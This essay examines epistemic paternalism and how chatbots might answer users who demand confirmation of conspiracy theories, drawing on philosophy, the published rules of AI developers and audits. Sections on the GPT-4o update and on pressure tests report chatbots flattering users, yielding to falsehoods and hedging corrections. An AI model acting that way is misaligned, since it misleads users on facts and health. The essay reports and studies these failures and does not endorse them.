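In *Harm to Self*, Joel Feinberg (1986) distinguishes soft paternalism, which he accepts, from hard paternalism, which he rejects. Soft paternalism protects someone from a choice that isn't fully voluntary, perhaps because she is drunk or doesn't know what she is doing. Hard paternalism overrides a choice she makes voluntarily and knowing the relevant facts. Tsai notes in *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships* that ignorance is a standard example of what makes an action less voluntary.

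Mill gives the example of a man about to step onto a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, Mill says, someone may pull him back without really infringing his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall in the river. The vaccine user doesn't want to get sicker, and until Thursday there is time to warn her. So telling her what the evidence shows is about the mildest intervention soft paternalism could allow.

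But the man on the bridge would presumably believe the warning, and the vaccine user may not. In an earlier paper, *Legal Paternalism* (1971), Feinberg imagines a patient who asks for a drug and insists his doctor is wrong that it will harm him. Feinberg sides with the doctor, because the expert is presumably right about medical facts and the patient, who thinks the drug is harmless, isn't choosing to take something harmful. By the same reasoning, the vaccine user thinks she is avoiding a treatment that hurts people, so she isn't choosing to go without one that works.

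This could justify far too much. If every factual mistake makes a choice involuntary, people could interfere with anyone who disagrees with the experts and call it soft paternalism. A believer in a medical cover-up also rejects the presumption in favour of experts. Feinberg's doctor, though, only refuses to write a prescription. A sensible way to apply the idea to a chatbot is to have it make sure the user has heard the main evidence and knows what she is risking. If she still wants to stay at home after that, continuing to treat her as uninformed because she isn't convinced would be hard paternalism.

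Bullock instead asks whether the person is competent to make decisions about her own inquiry. A child may not be, but the vaccine user is, so by this test correcting her against her wishes is hard paternalism even if she has the facts wrong. The two tests assess different things, since she is competent to decide what to read but may be badly informed when she decides about Thursday.

In the Moon-landing version, hardly anything she does depends on the belief, so there is no dangerous choice to protect her from. The only choice that might be uninformed is the request itself, if she doesn't know how readily the chatbot agrees with people, and one sentence is enough to tell her.

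Some philosophers think Feinberg is too strict about hard paternalism. Grill (2010), in *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*, reads him as holding that a person's own good can never count as a reason to limit her liberty. This would sometimes mean letting people seriously harm themselves by accident. But Feinberg's rule is about limiting liberty, and a short reply hardly does that. A chatbot can follow the rule and still tell the vaccine user that she is taking a risk.

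### Her claim to run her own inquiry

Philosophers who defend epistemic paternalism often argue that nobody could or should work everything out alone, so intellectual independence isn't worth much. Bullock agrees with them about independence but thinks they have overlooked the more important claim of a competent adult to decide whether other people interfere with her.

In Bullock's example, someone plays you physics lectures while you sleep. You wake up knowing some quantum mechanics, which doesn't interest you and makes no difference to your life. It seems right to be annoyed, and you could reasonably complain even if you had wanted to learn physics. If gaining knowledge can't justify the lectures, it may not justify pressing the truth about the Moon landing on someone who has asked you to stop.

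The best reply is that a sleeper can't object or stop listening, while the user is awake and started the conversation. Her objection to being corrected is therefore weaker when she can ignore the sentence than it would be if she were lectured in her sleep. It becomes stronger once she has heard the answer and said she wants to leave it there, because a chatbot that continues has less left to tell her and is overriding a clearer wish.

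Bullock doesn't think a person's claim not to be interfered with always outweighs the benefits of interfering. In another example, Daphne took a test for a gene that could give her children Tay-Sachs disease. She is now pregnant and no longer wants the result. She is growing more anxious, and her doctor knows she doesn't carry the gene. Telling her would override her decision, but Bullock thinks the benefits would probably outweigh that. Ahlstrom-Vij would allow epistemic interference only when no other kind of reason counts against it. Bullock replies that the person's claim not to be interfered with always does, so we have to weigh the reasons against each other.

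For the vaccine user, one unwelcome paragraph could prevent a serious illness, which easily justifies the intrusion. The Moon-landing user would gain a true belief about an event in 1969, which seems enough to justify an honest answer but not a second attempt to correct her after she has objected.

#### Better beliefs or a better life

Bullock also presents defenders of epistemic paternalism with a dilemma about why better beliefs matter. If they matter because they improve people's lives, epistemic paternalism is just ordinary paternalism, which can also recommend making people's beliefs worse. Exaggerating the dangers of drugs might keep people off them, and a doctor might relieve a patient's pain by deceiving her with a placebo. If better beliefs matter for their own sake, the example of the sleeper's physics lectures suggests that they don't matter enough to override someone's wishes.

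This is a problem for anyone who wants to correct the vaccine user purely for the sake of her health. The same argument would support telling her that the vaccine has no side effects, if that would get her to the clinic. The solution is to accept that her health is the reason to correct her and that there is a separate reason not to lie to her. A chatbot's duty to be honest doesn't have to come from a theory of paternalism. Bullock's dilemma is a reason not to treat improving someone's beliefs as a special justification for interfering, but it still allows open, truthful warnings about serious harm.

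#### Learning to work things out

A person might also lose something by having an AI settle the question for her. The legal scholar Thaddeus Pope lists the standard objections to hard paternalism, including that people develop by making their own choices and that they are usually the best judges of their own good. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) describes people handing over to an AI the work of forming and maintaining their beliefs. A user who drops her theory because the chatbot said so has a truer belief, but she may be no better at judging the next theory.

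The influence is also one-sided. Monti argues that chatbots shape how people deliberate but don't deliberate with them as partners. A friend who tries to change your mind may also be persuaded by you, whereas a chatbot may concede a point and then repeat its original claim to the next user.

However, a user who says "just confirm it" is also asking the AI to maintain her belief for her. If the worry is that she will stop thinking for herself, simply agreeing is worse than giving her a reason and a source she can open. The AI could also ask her what doubts she has, like the "street epistemologist" chatbot that Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) built. That leaves more of the thinking to her, though even a question is an intrusion if she has asked the AI to stop.

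### When the AI is wrong

So far we have assumed that the theory is false. If it is true, the chatbot is interfering with her inquiry and making her beliefs worse. It may still meet the third condition, because that condition concerns the chatbot's purpose, but the best excuse for interfering no longer applies.

*Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule on Conspiracy Theories* (Coady, 2018) gives the example of COINTELPRO, a secret programme the FBI ran under every president from Eisenhower to Nixon to infiltrate, disrupt and discredit left-wing groups, including the civil rights movement. It came to light because activists burgled an FBI office and stole documents. Suppose a civil rights organiser in 1965 could have asked a chatbot whether the FBI was secretly trying to break up her group. Working from newspapers and official statements, the chatbot might well have said no, and she would have been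 right to ignore that answer.

Coady adds that exposed conspiracies don't show that conspiracies usually come out, because we never hear about the ones that stay secret. This is a fair point about secrecy in general, but it doesn't make any particular theory likely, and it matters little when the evidence comes from many independent sources, as it does for the Moon landing.

A chatbot can best address the problem of error by limiting itself to what it knows. In 1965, "that isn't happening" would have been false, but the chatbot could truthfully have said "I don't know of any public evidence for that", which would also have left the organiser with a reason to keep looking. With the vaccine rumour, it might be able to say that large trials found the vaccine safe, but not what was said in a company's private meetings. Refusing to correct anything for fear of being wrong would also be a mistake,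 since most claims labelled "conspiracy theories" are false.

### A few companies and what counts as settled

A doctor who is wrong about a vaccine misleads her own patients. In a hypothetical case where a thousand doctors each have a 2% chance of being wrong and their mistakes are independent, about 20 of them are wrong, and a patient who gets a second opinion will usually find out. If everyone asks the same chatbot and it has a 2% chance of being wrong, either everyone is misled or no one is. The expected number of mistakes is the same, but asking the chatbot again won't reveal them.

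Goldman was already cautious about this in 1991. He thought paternalism by a private individual was very different from paternalism by the state or another powerful organisation. Aird turns the worry into a puzzle, which runs roughly as follows:

1. There are good reasons to fight COVID misinformation with paternalistic policies, such as removing false posts and banning the people who spread them.
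2. Whoever runs such policies should be in a position to act reliably in people's epistemic interests.
3. Only governments and large corporations have the power to run them.
4. Governments and large corporations aren't in that position.
5. So nobody can put the policies in place.
6. So nobody can fight the misinformation effectively.

For the first step, Aird cites a study which found that sharing of fake news articles on Facebook fell by 75% after the company banned advertising by fake news sites. For the fourth, he cites the misleading evidence that governments used to justify the Iraq War and a whistleblower's report that Facebook knew its algorithm was radicalising users and didn't fix the problem. He adds that the puzzle may be unavoidable, because conspiracy theories probably spread most where institutions are untrustworthy, and those institutions shouldn't have this power. Trustworthy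 institutions could use it safely but would need it less.

The sixth step doesn't follow from the fifth unless only paternalistic policies work, and Aird says his argument doesn't depend on this. The debunking dialogues suggest that open argument also works. The puzzle is also about removing information, while a chatbot that disagrees with the user doesn't remove anything she has read.

But an AI company does decide what its chatbot says and leaves out, and the fourth step applies to it too. Aird distrusts social media companies because they want to keep people on their sites and put that ahead of the truth. A chatbot company with the same aim gains more when its chatbot agrees with the user than when it corrects her. So anyone who distrusts the company has at least as much reason to doubt its chatbot when it confirms a conspiracy theory as when it rejects one.

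Croce argues that someone who interferes with another person's inquiry needs certain intellectual virtues, and extends this to groups and institutions. A user would find it hard to check whether an AI company has these virtues. She can more easily check a claim if the chatbot gives its source and level of confidence. She can also ask another company's chatbot, but it may repeat the same mistake, since different companies train their models on much of the same text.

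A company can't avoid influencing what people believe by having its chatbot stay neutral. If millions of people ask whether a vaccine is safe, an answer of "yes", "no" or "opinions differ" will influence many of them. The more often an AI is right, the more tempting it is to let it steer people's choices. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) identifies an early form of this temptation in "nudges", small changes to how people see their options that are meant to steer them toward better choices.

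### Cognitive infiltration

Harvard law professors Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule made the best-known proposal for covert correction in *Conspiracy Theories* (2009). They argue that most people who believe false and harmful conspiracy theories aren't mentally ill but have a "crippled epistemology", meaning that they get their information from very few sources. Within their group, the theory may even be reasonable to believe. It is also hard to correct, because believers can suspect anyone who argues against it of being part of the plot.

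Sunstein and Vermeule therefore suggest that governments engage in "cognitive infiltration" of extremist groups. Officials or their allies would join chat rooms, online networks or real meetings and raise doubts about the theories. They could identify themselves, as Arabic-speaking US State Department officials had done on radical Islamist websites, or take part anonymously or under false identities. Sunstein and Vermeule accept that covert participation could backfire if anyone found out, but they think discovery might also help, because members would start to distrust each other and the group would find it harder to organise.

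The anonymous version is paternalistic in that it interferes with people's inquiry without consulting them, partly to give them better information. It isn't only paternalistic, because it also aims to prevent violence. Its defenders can appeal to Mill's first principle when a group is dangerous, but not when its members only think that NASA faked the Moon landing.

Coady makes several objections to Sunstein and Vermeule's proposal. They say that open societies don't keep government secrets for long, yet they recommend a secret government programme. If its targets discovered it, they would have a true conspiracy theory to add to the ones they already believe. Covert government propaganda also appears to be illegal in the United States. Finally, the proposal assumes a well-motivated government, and anyone who could safely assume that would have little need to worry about conspiracies by officials.

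Not all of Coady's criticism is fair. He writes as if officials would have to hide who they were, but the proposal includes an open version, which avoids most of these objections. He also accuses Sunstein and Vermeule of treating all conspiracy theories as false after admitting that some are true, but some of the sentences he quotes come just after they limit the discussion to false ones. They do sometimes drop this limit, as in the summary of their 2008 working paper, where they call infiltration "the best response" and say that people who hold conspiracy theories typically have a crippled epistemology.

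The objection about motives is harder to answer. Sunstein and Vermeule call a well-motivated government a standard assumption in policy analysis, but they also note that the Bush administration spread a conspiracy theory about Saddam Hussein and September 11. COINTELPRO is the obvious example of infiltration without good motives. Sunstein and Vermeule say they don't mean "1960s-style infiltration" for surveillance, but people inside a group can't tell which kind of infiltration they face. According to Coady, Sunstein was presenting infiltration as one option among several by 2014.

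Later evidence also weakens the case for the covert version. Sunstein and Vermeule thought that giving people credible information doesn't work in any straightforward way against conspiracy theories. The debunking dialogues have since persuaded people with evidence, even when they knew the AI's aim. A government that can persuade people openly has less reason to do it under a false name.

Their less dramatic suggestion may matter more for chatbots. They say a government can supply independent experts with information and prod them from behind the scenes, as long as nobody sees it controlling them. An AI company could easily fill the expert's role. If health officials privately asked it to have its chatbot defend a vaccine, every statement in the replies might be true. But the vaccine user already suspects officials and a company of working together in secret. If she found out, she would be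 right about that, and she would have good reason to distrust what the chatbot told her next.

Wardle and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers covertly used AI chatbots to argue with people on Change My View, a Reddit forum, without permission and against the forum's rules. People go there to have their opinions challenged, so they had agreed to a debate, but not with a machine as part of an experiment. If the aim was only to measure persuasion, the experiment wasn't paternalistic under Ahlstrom-Vij's third condition, because nobody was doing it for the users' good. Wardle and colleagues want an independent board to help assess the ethics of persuading people on different topics. Such a board might stop experiments like this one, but it would have to judge which questions are settled enough for an AI to argue only one side.

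## How an assistant can answer the request

When a user types "I don't need a debate. Just confirm it," the chatbot has to choose a reply within seconds, based only on what she has written and with no board to review its choice. It can do more than agree or argue. The table gives seven possible replies to each version of the example, again assuming that both theories are false.

| Approach | Moon landing | Vaccine |
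|---|---|---|
| Agree | "Yes, NASA staged it. You're right." | "Yes, they're covering it up. You're right not to trust them." |
| Agree inside a labelled role-play | "Fiction from here on. The engineer lowers his voice: 'We shot it in a hangar.'" | "I can write that scene, but it won't tell you anything about your own vaccine." |
| Give the best case, marked as one-sided | "Here is what believers argue, without the replies. I don't find it convincing, and I can tell you why." | "Drug companies have hidden harms before, and this one profits from the vaccine. That makes a cover-up possible, but it isn't evidence of one here." |
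| Acknowledge the feeling only | "It's horrible when people laugh at you for asking." | "It makes sense to be frightened about Thursday. What worries you most?" |
| State the evidence once and leave it | "I can't confirm it, because I think the landing was real. The flag had a rod along the top. I'm happy to leave it there." | "I can't confirm that. The published trials don't show the harm you describe, though I can't know what people said in private. Please ask your doctor before Thursday what happens if you skip it." |
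| Ask questions | "What would convince you that the landing was real?" | "If you were wrong about this, would you want to know before Thursday?" |
| Argue until she yields | "You still haven't explained the Moon rocks. Let's go through them again." | "You keep avoiding my point about the trials." |

These replies differ in how accurate her belief ends up, whether the chatbot says something it believes is false, how much control she keeps over the conversation, and how much she can reasonably trust the chatbot afterwards.

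### What the replies cost

Agreeing is the worst of the seven for accuracy and honesty, and it also damages trust in the chatbot's answers on other subjects. Suppose she asks a month later whether a new rash is serious, and the chatbot tells her it's harmless. If she has learned that it tells her what she wants to hear, even a correct answer is useless to her. Otherwise, she may rely on the answer when she shouldn't.

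A chatbot can write the same sentences in a role-play without the same dishonesty. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, lets a model invent government statistics for a user's satirical article because the user doesn't expect them to be true. The Moon-landing scene is fine for the same reason, at least while the user remembers that it's fiction. That is harder to remember forty messages after the scene was set up, when the engineer character is still answering her questions. If the vaccine user interrupts a role-play to ask "So should I cancel?", the chatbot has to stop playing the character and answer her.

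The chatbot can honestly give her the one-sided case, which is much of what she asked for. But the case can make her beliefs less accurate, since even true claims can make a false theory more convincing. Costello and colleagues warned their participants only afterwards, so their results don't show how much a label at the start would help. A label that names what is missing ("I've left out the photographs from lunar orbit") probably helps more than a general warning. In the vaccine version, it seems safer to put the main reply next to each argument, even though that makes the case less one-sided than she wanted.

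A chatbot can acknowledge the user's feelings without being dishonest, as long as it doesn't also endorse the theory. OpenAI gives the example of a user who has cheated on a girlfriend and asks whether she'll ever forgive it. The model may sympathise, but it mustn't promise that she will, because OpenAI doesn't allow even white lies. Sympathy alone can still mislead, because a user who asks the chatbot to confirm a theory and gets only kindness may think it has agreed. The chatbot can prevent this by also saying that it disagrees, as in "I don't think there's a cover-up, but I can see why you're scared".

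If the chatbot states the evidence once, it will lose some of the user's approval, and she may end the conversation. She remains almost entirely free to choose, since she can ignore the reply or ask for more. Stopping there may also leave her beliefs nearly as accurate as a longer discussion would. In the debunking experiments, a single message seemed to have most of the effect of a full dialogue, at least when the AI knew the person's reasons for believing the theory.

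Questions are less intrusive, and in the street epistemology experiment, a chatbot that mostly asked questions seemed to lower belief. But a chatbot can also use questions to hide its own view. If it thinks the landing was real and asks one innocent-sounding question after another, the user may reasonably feel that it's steering her toward that conclusion. It can avoid this by giving its view when she asks for it, or sooner.

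Arguing until she yields restricts her choice the most. If she finally types "fine, you're right", that doesn't show whether she was persuaded or worn out. The debunking experiments don't support this approach, because their dialogues ended after a few rounds whether or not the participant had given in.

The chatbot can also combine several of these approaches in one short reply. It could tell the vaccine user that her fear makes sense, explain why it can't confirm a cover-up, and ask what worries her most. With the Moon-landing user, it could give its view in one sentence and offer to write the scene.

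### OpenAI's flat-Earth example

OpenAI has published an answer to a very similar request and has changed it over time. The first draft of its Model Spec, announced in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), had a default headed "Don't try to change anyone's mind". The model was to inform people without trying to influence them, while making them feel heard. When these aims conflicted with the facts, it was to present the facts but acknowledge that people can believe whatever they want.

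OpenAI's example is a user who assumes that the Earth is flat. The model should mention the scientific consensus that it's roughly a sphere and ask why the user wants to know. If the user then insists that it's flat, the ideal reply is "Everyone's entitled to their own beliefs, and I'm not here to persuade you!" In the example of a bad reply, the model apologizes, refuses to "endorse" the claim and lectures the user about misconceptions.

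The ideal reply is polite and contains nothing false, but it changes the subject from whether the Earth is flat to whether the user is entitled to believe it, which nobody had questioned. A user who wanted a yes could take the reply to mean that the question is unsettled. OpenAI seems to have been unsure about this too, since it asked for feedback on this principle in particular, including on how a model should avoid reinforcing misinformation and how anyone should determine the facts.

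In February 2025, OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec. According to *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025), a model should avoid steering users with an agenda but should give critical feedback when appropriate, which people had asked for. The new version included a rule against sycophancy. In the October 2025 version, that rule requires the factual content of an answer to stay the same however the user phrases the question. The model may empathise with why someone holds a view, but it shouldn't change its position just to agree.

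The flat-Earth example remains in October 2025, but its ending has changed. When the user insists, the model now replies, "Scientific consensus says otherwise, but I'm not here to persuade you!" This is no pushier than the old reply, and it makes the correct answer clear.

OpenAI also added a branch in which the user gives a reason, that the horizon looks flat. The model then explains that the Earth is too big for anyone to see the curve from the ground, and that a departing ship's hull disappears before its masts do. So how much the model argues depends on whether the user wants to discuss the claim. If a user said that the flag on the Moon seems to wave, the model would explain that a rod held it out, but it would answer in one sentence if the user only said "just confirm it".

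OpenAI also takes the stakes into account. By default, the model should assume that users' long-term goals include learning and finding the truth, and should briefly point out when a conversation seems to work against their goals. In one example, a user who has been saving for a home wants help with a resignation letter for the next day, and the model mentions the savings before writing anything. In another, someone asks whether it's bad to use fentanyl twice a week, and the model explains the risk of overdose without scolding. The model should respond to the vaccine user's message in the same way. Once she understands the concern, it should respect her decision and never become "annoying, persistent, or argumentative".

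#### Persuasion on request

These rules would bar an ordinary chatbot from most of the debunking dialogues in the experiments, because the researchers told the AI to persuade people who hadn't asked to be persuaded. OpenAI does allow a model to argue against a user's view on request. Its example is a user who writes that taxes are bad and adds "Change my mind."

Conspiracy theories about elections are awkward to handle because OpenAI forbids content designed to manipulate the political views of a particular person. Even if a 41-year-old father asks the model to change his own mind about a candidate, it should give him relevant information and general arguments, but no persuasion tailored to him. Otherwise, anyone could get such material by pretending to be the person they wanted to influence. This precaution may be sensible, but if someone believes an election was stolen because of a particular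 video, a useful correction has to address that video. Answering someone's stated reasons is different from playing on their fears as a parent, but OpenAI's examples don't show exactly where tailored persuasion begins.

### Whether she can order the chatbot to agree

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) appears to leave a loophole, because it describes truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that a user can override, though only with an explicit instruction. Asking explicitly for "a different factual stance" keeps the change transparent. In the February 2025 text, OpenAI (2025) preferred to let users adjust as many of its instructions as possible, partly to avoid being paternalistic.

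"Just confirm it" is a very explicit instruction, and one of OpenAI's own examples makes it look even more like a valid override. In the example, a frustrated user says, "I don't want to hear about both sides!", and the model agrees to frame things from the user's perspective for the rest of the conversation. That seems reasonable for tax policy, but if the user believes the Moon landing was faked, framing everything from her perspective soon amounts to telling her that NASA staged it.

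But she thinks the theory is true and wants the chatbot to back her up, so she hasn't asked it to depart from the truth. An instruction that overrode the default would be more like "Tell me it was staged, even though you don't think so." Anyone who typed that would know the answer didn't reflect what the chatbot thought. OpenAI's reason for requiring explicit instructions supports this reading, since a change of stance isn't transparent to someone who mistakes the reply for the model's honest assessment.

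The chatbot can settle the matter by asking, "I don't think it's true. Do you want me to write as if it were?" That way, she knows what she is choosing. If she says yes, the chatbot can write the labelled role-play from the table. In the vaccine version, the chatbot would still have reason to decline, because even after a clear request there is a danger that she'll act on what she reads.

### The GPT-4o update

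In April 2025, two months after publishing its rule against sycophancy, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that violated the rule. GPT-4o was then the standard model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. Users quickly noticed that the updated model praised almost everything they wrote. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and admitted that the model's replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" and that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

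OpenAI later explained that it had, among other changes, started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. It concluded that the changes together had weakened another reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Before the launch, some of its expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the users who tried it seemed to like it, and the company went ahead. The ratings reflected users' approval in the moment, so training on them rewarded flattery on a very large scale, even if nobody at OpenAI wanted that.

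Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) use the episode in *SpecEval* to argue that outsiders should check whether models follow their developers' rules. They wrote tests for each rule, ran them on 16 models, and used AI models to judge the replies. On average, GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules 79% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's 2023 principles 84% of the time. These scores are rough. For instance, under OpenAI's rule about preventing imminent harm, the judges marked replies as violations for explaining how to give CPR, which might have saved someone's life.

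All of those models are now old. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its newer models follow the rules better, though still not fully. Some of the gap is deliberate, because OpenAI writes the rules to describe how it wants its models to behave up to about three months in the future.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic sets a stricter standard for honesty. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude, which it uses in training and which mostly explains why it wants Claude to behave as it does. Anthropic describes honesty as close to an absolute rule, though it isn't one of the few in the document. Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive the people it talks to, even with white lies.

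The rule against lying also covers false impressions that Claude creates on purpose through true statements or selective framing (paltering). A reply that told the Moon-landing user only about the waving flag and the missing stars would break this rule even if every sentence were true. Arguing one side at a user's request, or playing a role she has set up, isn't lying, because neither is a sincere assertion.

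In the constitution, Anthropic also asks Claude to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions by their own reasoning, and to appeal to their emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. If Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it was influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. By that test, cherry-picking facts to get the vaccine user to the clinic is as suspect as using flattery that discourages her from going.

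Anthropic still wants Claude to speak plainly where the evidence is clear, though it wants Claude to be reticent about its opinions on divisive political questions. Its example of clear evidence is, again, the shape of the Earth. The two companies nearly agree on correcting the user openly. They differ more on explicit requests for a falsehood. OpenAI treats such a request as a user's right to change a default, while Anthropic considers whether the words are a sincere assertion. In practice, both approaches would let the assistant write the labelled scene but not give an unlabelled yes.

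### How chatbots answer in tests

FitzGerald and colleagues at Queensland University of Technology asked seven chatbots about nine conspiracy theories. Five were old and thoroughly debunked, and four concerned events in the news at the time. The answers varied widely by chatbot and by theory. The chatbots were most careful about September 11 and theories with a racist element, and much more willing to speculate about who killed President Kennedy. This suggests that developers had prepared for the theories most likely to embarrass them, which does little to help a chatbot respond when a user asks about a new vaccine rumour.

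The audit tested early chatbots such as ChatGPT 3.5, so its results are weak evidence about current ones. It also used questions that a merely curious person might ask, such as "Are chemtrails real?" A user who demands confirmation puts more pressure on the chatbot.

Other researchers have tested how models respond to pressure from users, but mostly on ordinary facts, and their results differ widely. In the tests Hedrih described, models seldom affirmed a false claim even when the user kept repeating it. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* describes an audit with more than 40,000 questions about popular films and novels. Gemini and DeepSeek accepted and repeated falsehoods nearly half the time after a subtle nudge from the user, while Claude resisted best. Models are presumably more confident that a square has four sides than they are about the plot of a novel.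 If so, neither result shows how often models give in to pressure in general, and their responses to a recent vaccine rumour may be closer to their responses about novels.

#### Disagreement that people don't notice

These audits mostly measure whether a model disagrees, but a user also has to notice the disagreement. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested this on seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 2,685 false statements taken from exam questions in five languages. In some tests, the user asked whether a statement was true. In others, a student asked for study resources about it or a professor asked for academic papers, without asking whether it was true.

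When the user wanted resources or papers, the models pushed back in 65.3% of their replies. But typically fewer than half of those replies said outright that the statement was wrong. The rest only hinted at it, with phrases like "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification". In 29.4% of all replies to students and professors, the model mixed pushback with praise or confirmation, usually putting the positive part first. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in 60.1% of its replies.

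A study with 300 people then found that such ambiguous replies may fail to correct a false belief. Some readers took them as neutral or even as agreement. Many audits would count the reply "That's a fascinating question, and many people share your doubts, though most historians take a different view" as disagreement. But if the Moon-landing user is 80% sure and hoping for a yes, they may hear it as encouragement.

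Kindness can obscure a correction. A chatbot can be warm toward the person and still blunt about the claim, but it should probably state its disagreement first. A short sentence such as "I don't think NASA staged the moon landing" stays clear even when sympathy follows it.

The models also pushed back less when the user attributed a false statement to a textbook than to a friend. That makes some sense, because textbooks are usually right. But when a user says that a doctor told her about a vaccine cover-up, her source gives her a better reason to believe the theory and might also make the chatbot less likely to tell her that it is false.

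#### Correction as support for agency

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) measures how far AI assistants support human agency, meaning a person's capacity to shape her future through her own actions. It counts correcting a claim the user never asked the assistant to check as support, even though this may seem like taking over her thinking, because someone with false information may act against her own goals.

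In each of 500 tests of this behaviour, a simulated user sent a paragraph full of factual claims, one of them false, and asked for nothing. An AI judge took points off the model's reply if it handled the error badly. The 25 models averaged 39.6%, and xAI's models scored highest at 50.6%. A reply could earn partial credit, so these scores are not the percentage of errors the models corrected. Typically, a model neither mentioned the false claim nor repeated it as true.

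That resembles the case in the discussion of paternalism where a user mentions the Moon hoax while asking for help with a quiz. A user who says "just confirm it" goes further by telling the chatbot that she doesn't want a correction. The benchmark can't show whether ignoring that wish supports her agency. Newer models have also replaced the ones it tested, the latest of which were GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude 4.1 Opus.

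Another part of the benchmark helps to show where correction should stop. The user holds an unusual value, such as caring a lot about palindromes, and has to choose between it and something conventional like money. Sturgeon and colleagues give high scores to models that accept the value and low scores to those that steer the user toward the money. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but did worst on this part, at 25.1%. A model can evidently respect users in some ways and still push conventional values on them.

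Together, these two tests suggest that a chatbot should correct the user's factual errors but not try to change her values. It is a question of fact whether officials are hiding a vaccine's harms, but she can decide how much extra risk of illness to accept to avoid a treatment she dreads, provided she knows roughly what the risk is. The distinction isn't always clear, since "I don't trust companies that profit from illness" is partly a value and partly a prediction about how those companies behave.

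Sturgeon and colleagues warn against using their scores to rank chatbots, and their data support that caution. When 468 people rated some of the same replies, any one person's ratings agreed only weakly with the average of the others (0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). People disagree about what it means for a chatbot to support someone's agency, so developers have no agreed standard to follow.

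### When she wants to explore the theory

Some users want to explore a conspiracy theory more than they want it confirmed. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google, write about AI systems that will increasingly find, judge and pass on information by themselves. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, they discuss a user who sincerely wants to explore the idea that the Earth is flat. An AI that only served this user's curiosity might explain the theory's logic, leading figures and supposed evidence thoroughly and without judgment. That would satisfy the user but might also make the theory look respectable and help it spread.

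Marchal and colleagues suggest that all AI assistants could, at a minimum, refuse to produce content that incites violence or poses "a clear and immediate public health risk". For other requests, the assistant would add the wider context by default and let the user decide where the conversation goes. The flat-Earth user could have the tour, which would include the scientific consensus.

The same policy works well for the Moon landing. A chatbot can explain who first claimed that NASA staged it, which photographs convinced people and why the idea spread, without endorsing the idea. It can also give the standard reply to each argument, and the user may well find this more interesting than a simple yes.

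The vaccine version is harder to classify. One person who misses a vaccine appointment mainly puts herself at risk, which may not count as a public health risk. But a chatbot talks to many people, and the same persuasive reply could lead thousands of them to miss their appointments. Marchal and colleagues don't say how to judge a reply that endangers the public only when many people read it. A developer has to decide this in advance, because each conversation involves only one user.

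They also distinguish what a user wants now from her longer-term interest in understanding things, and they'd rather have an AI support her reasoning than replace it. It can do this by making its claims easy to challenge. On request, it should be able to explain how it reached a conclusion, how it weighed conflicting evidence and what would change its mind. It could tell the vaccine user, "I'd think differently if independent researchers found more of these illnesses in vaccinated people than in similar unvaccinated people." She can then check for that evidence, which is more useful than looking for another chatbot that agrees with her.

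Too much explanation could backfire. Marchal and colleagues cite research in which people either ignored complex explanations or trusted a system more just because it had given one. They propose replies that let people choose whether to see the evidence behind a claim. For a user who has said that she doesn't need a debate, that could mean one plain sentence of disagreement, with sources she can open if she wants.
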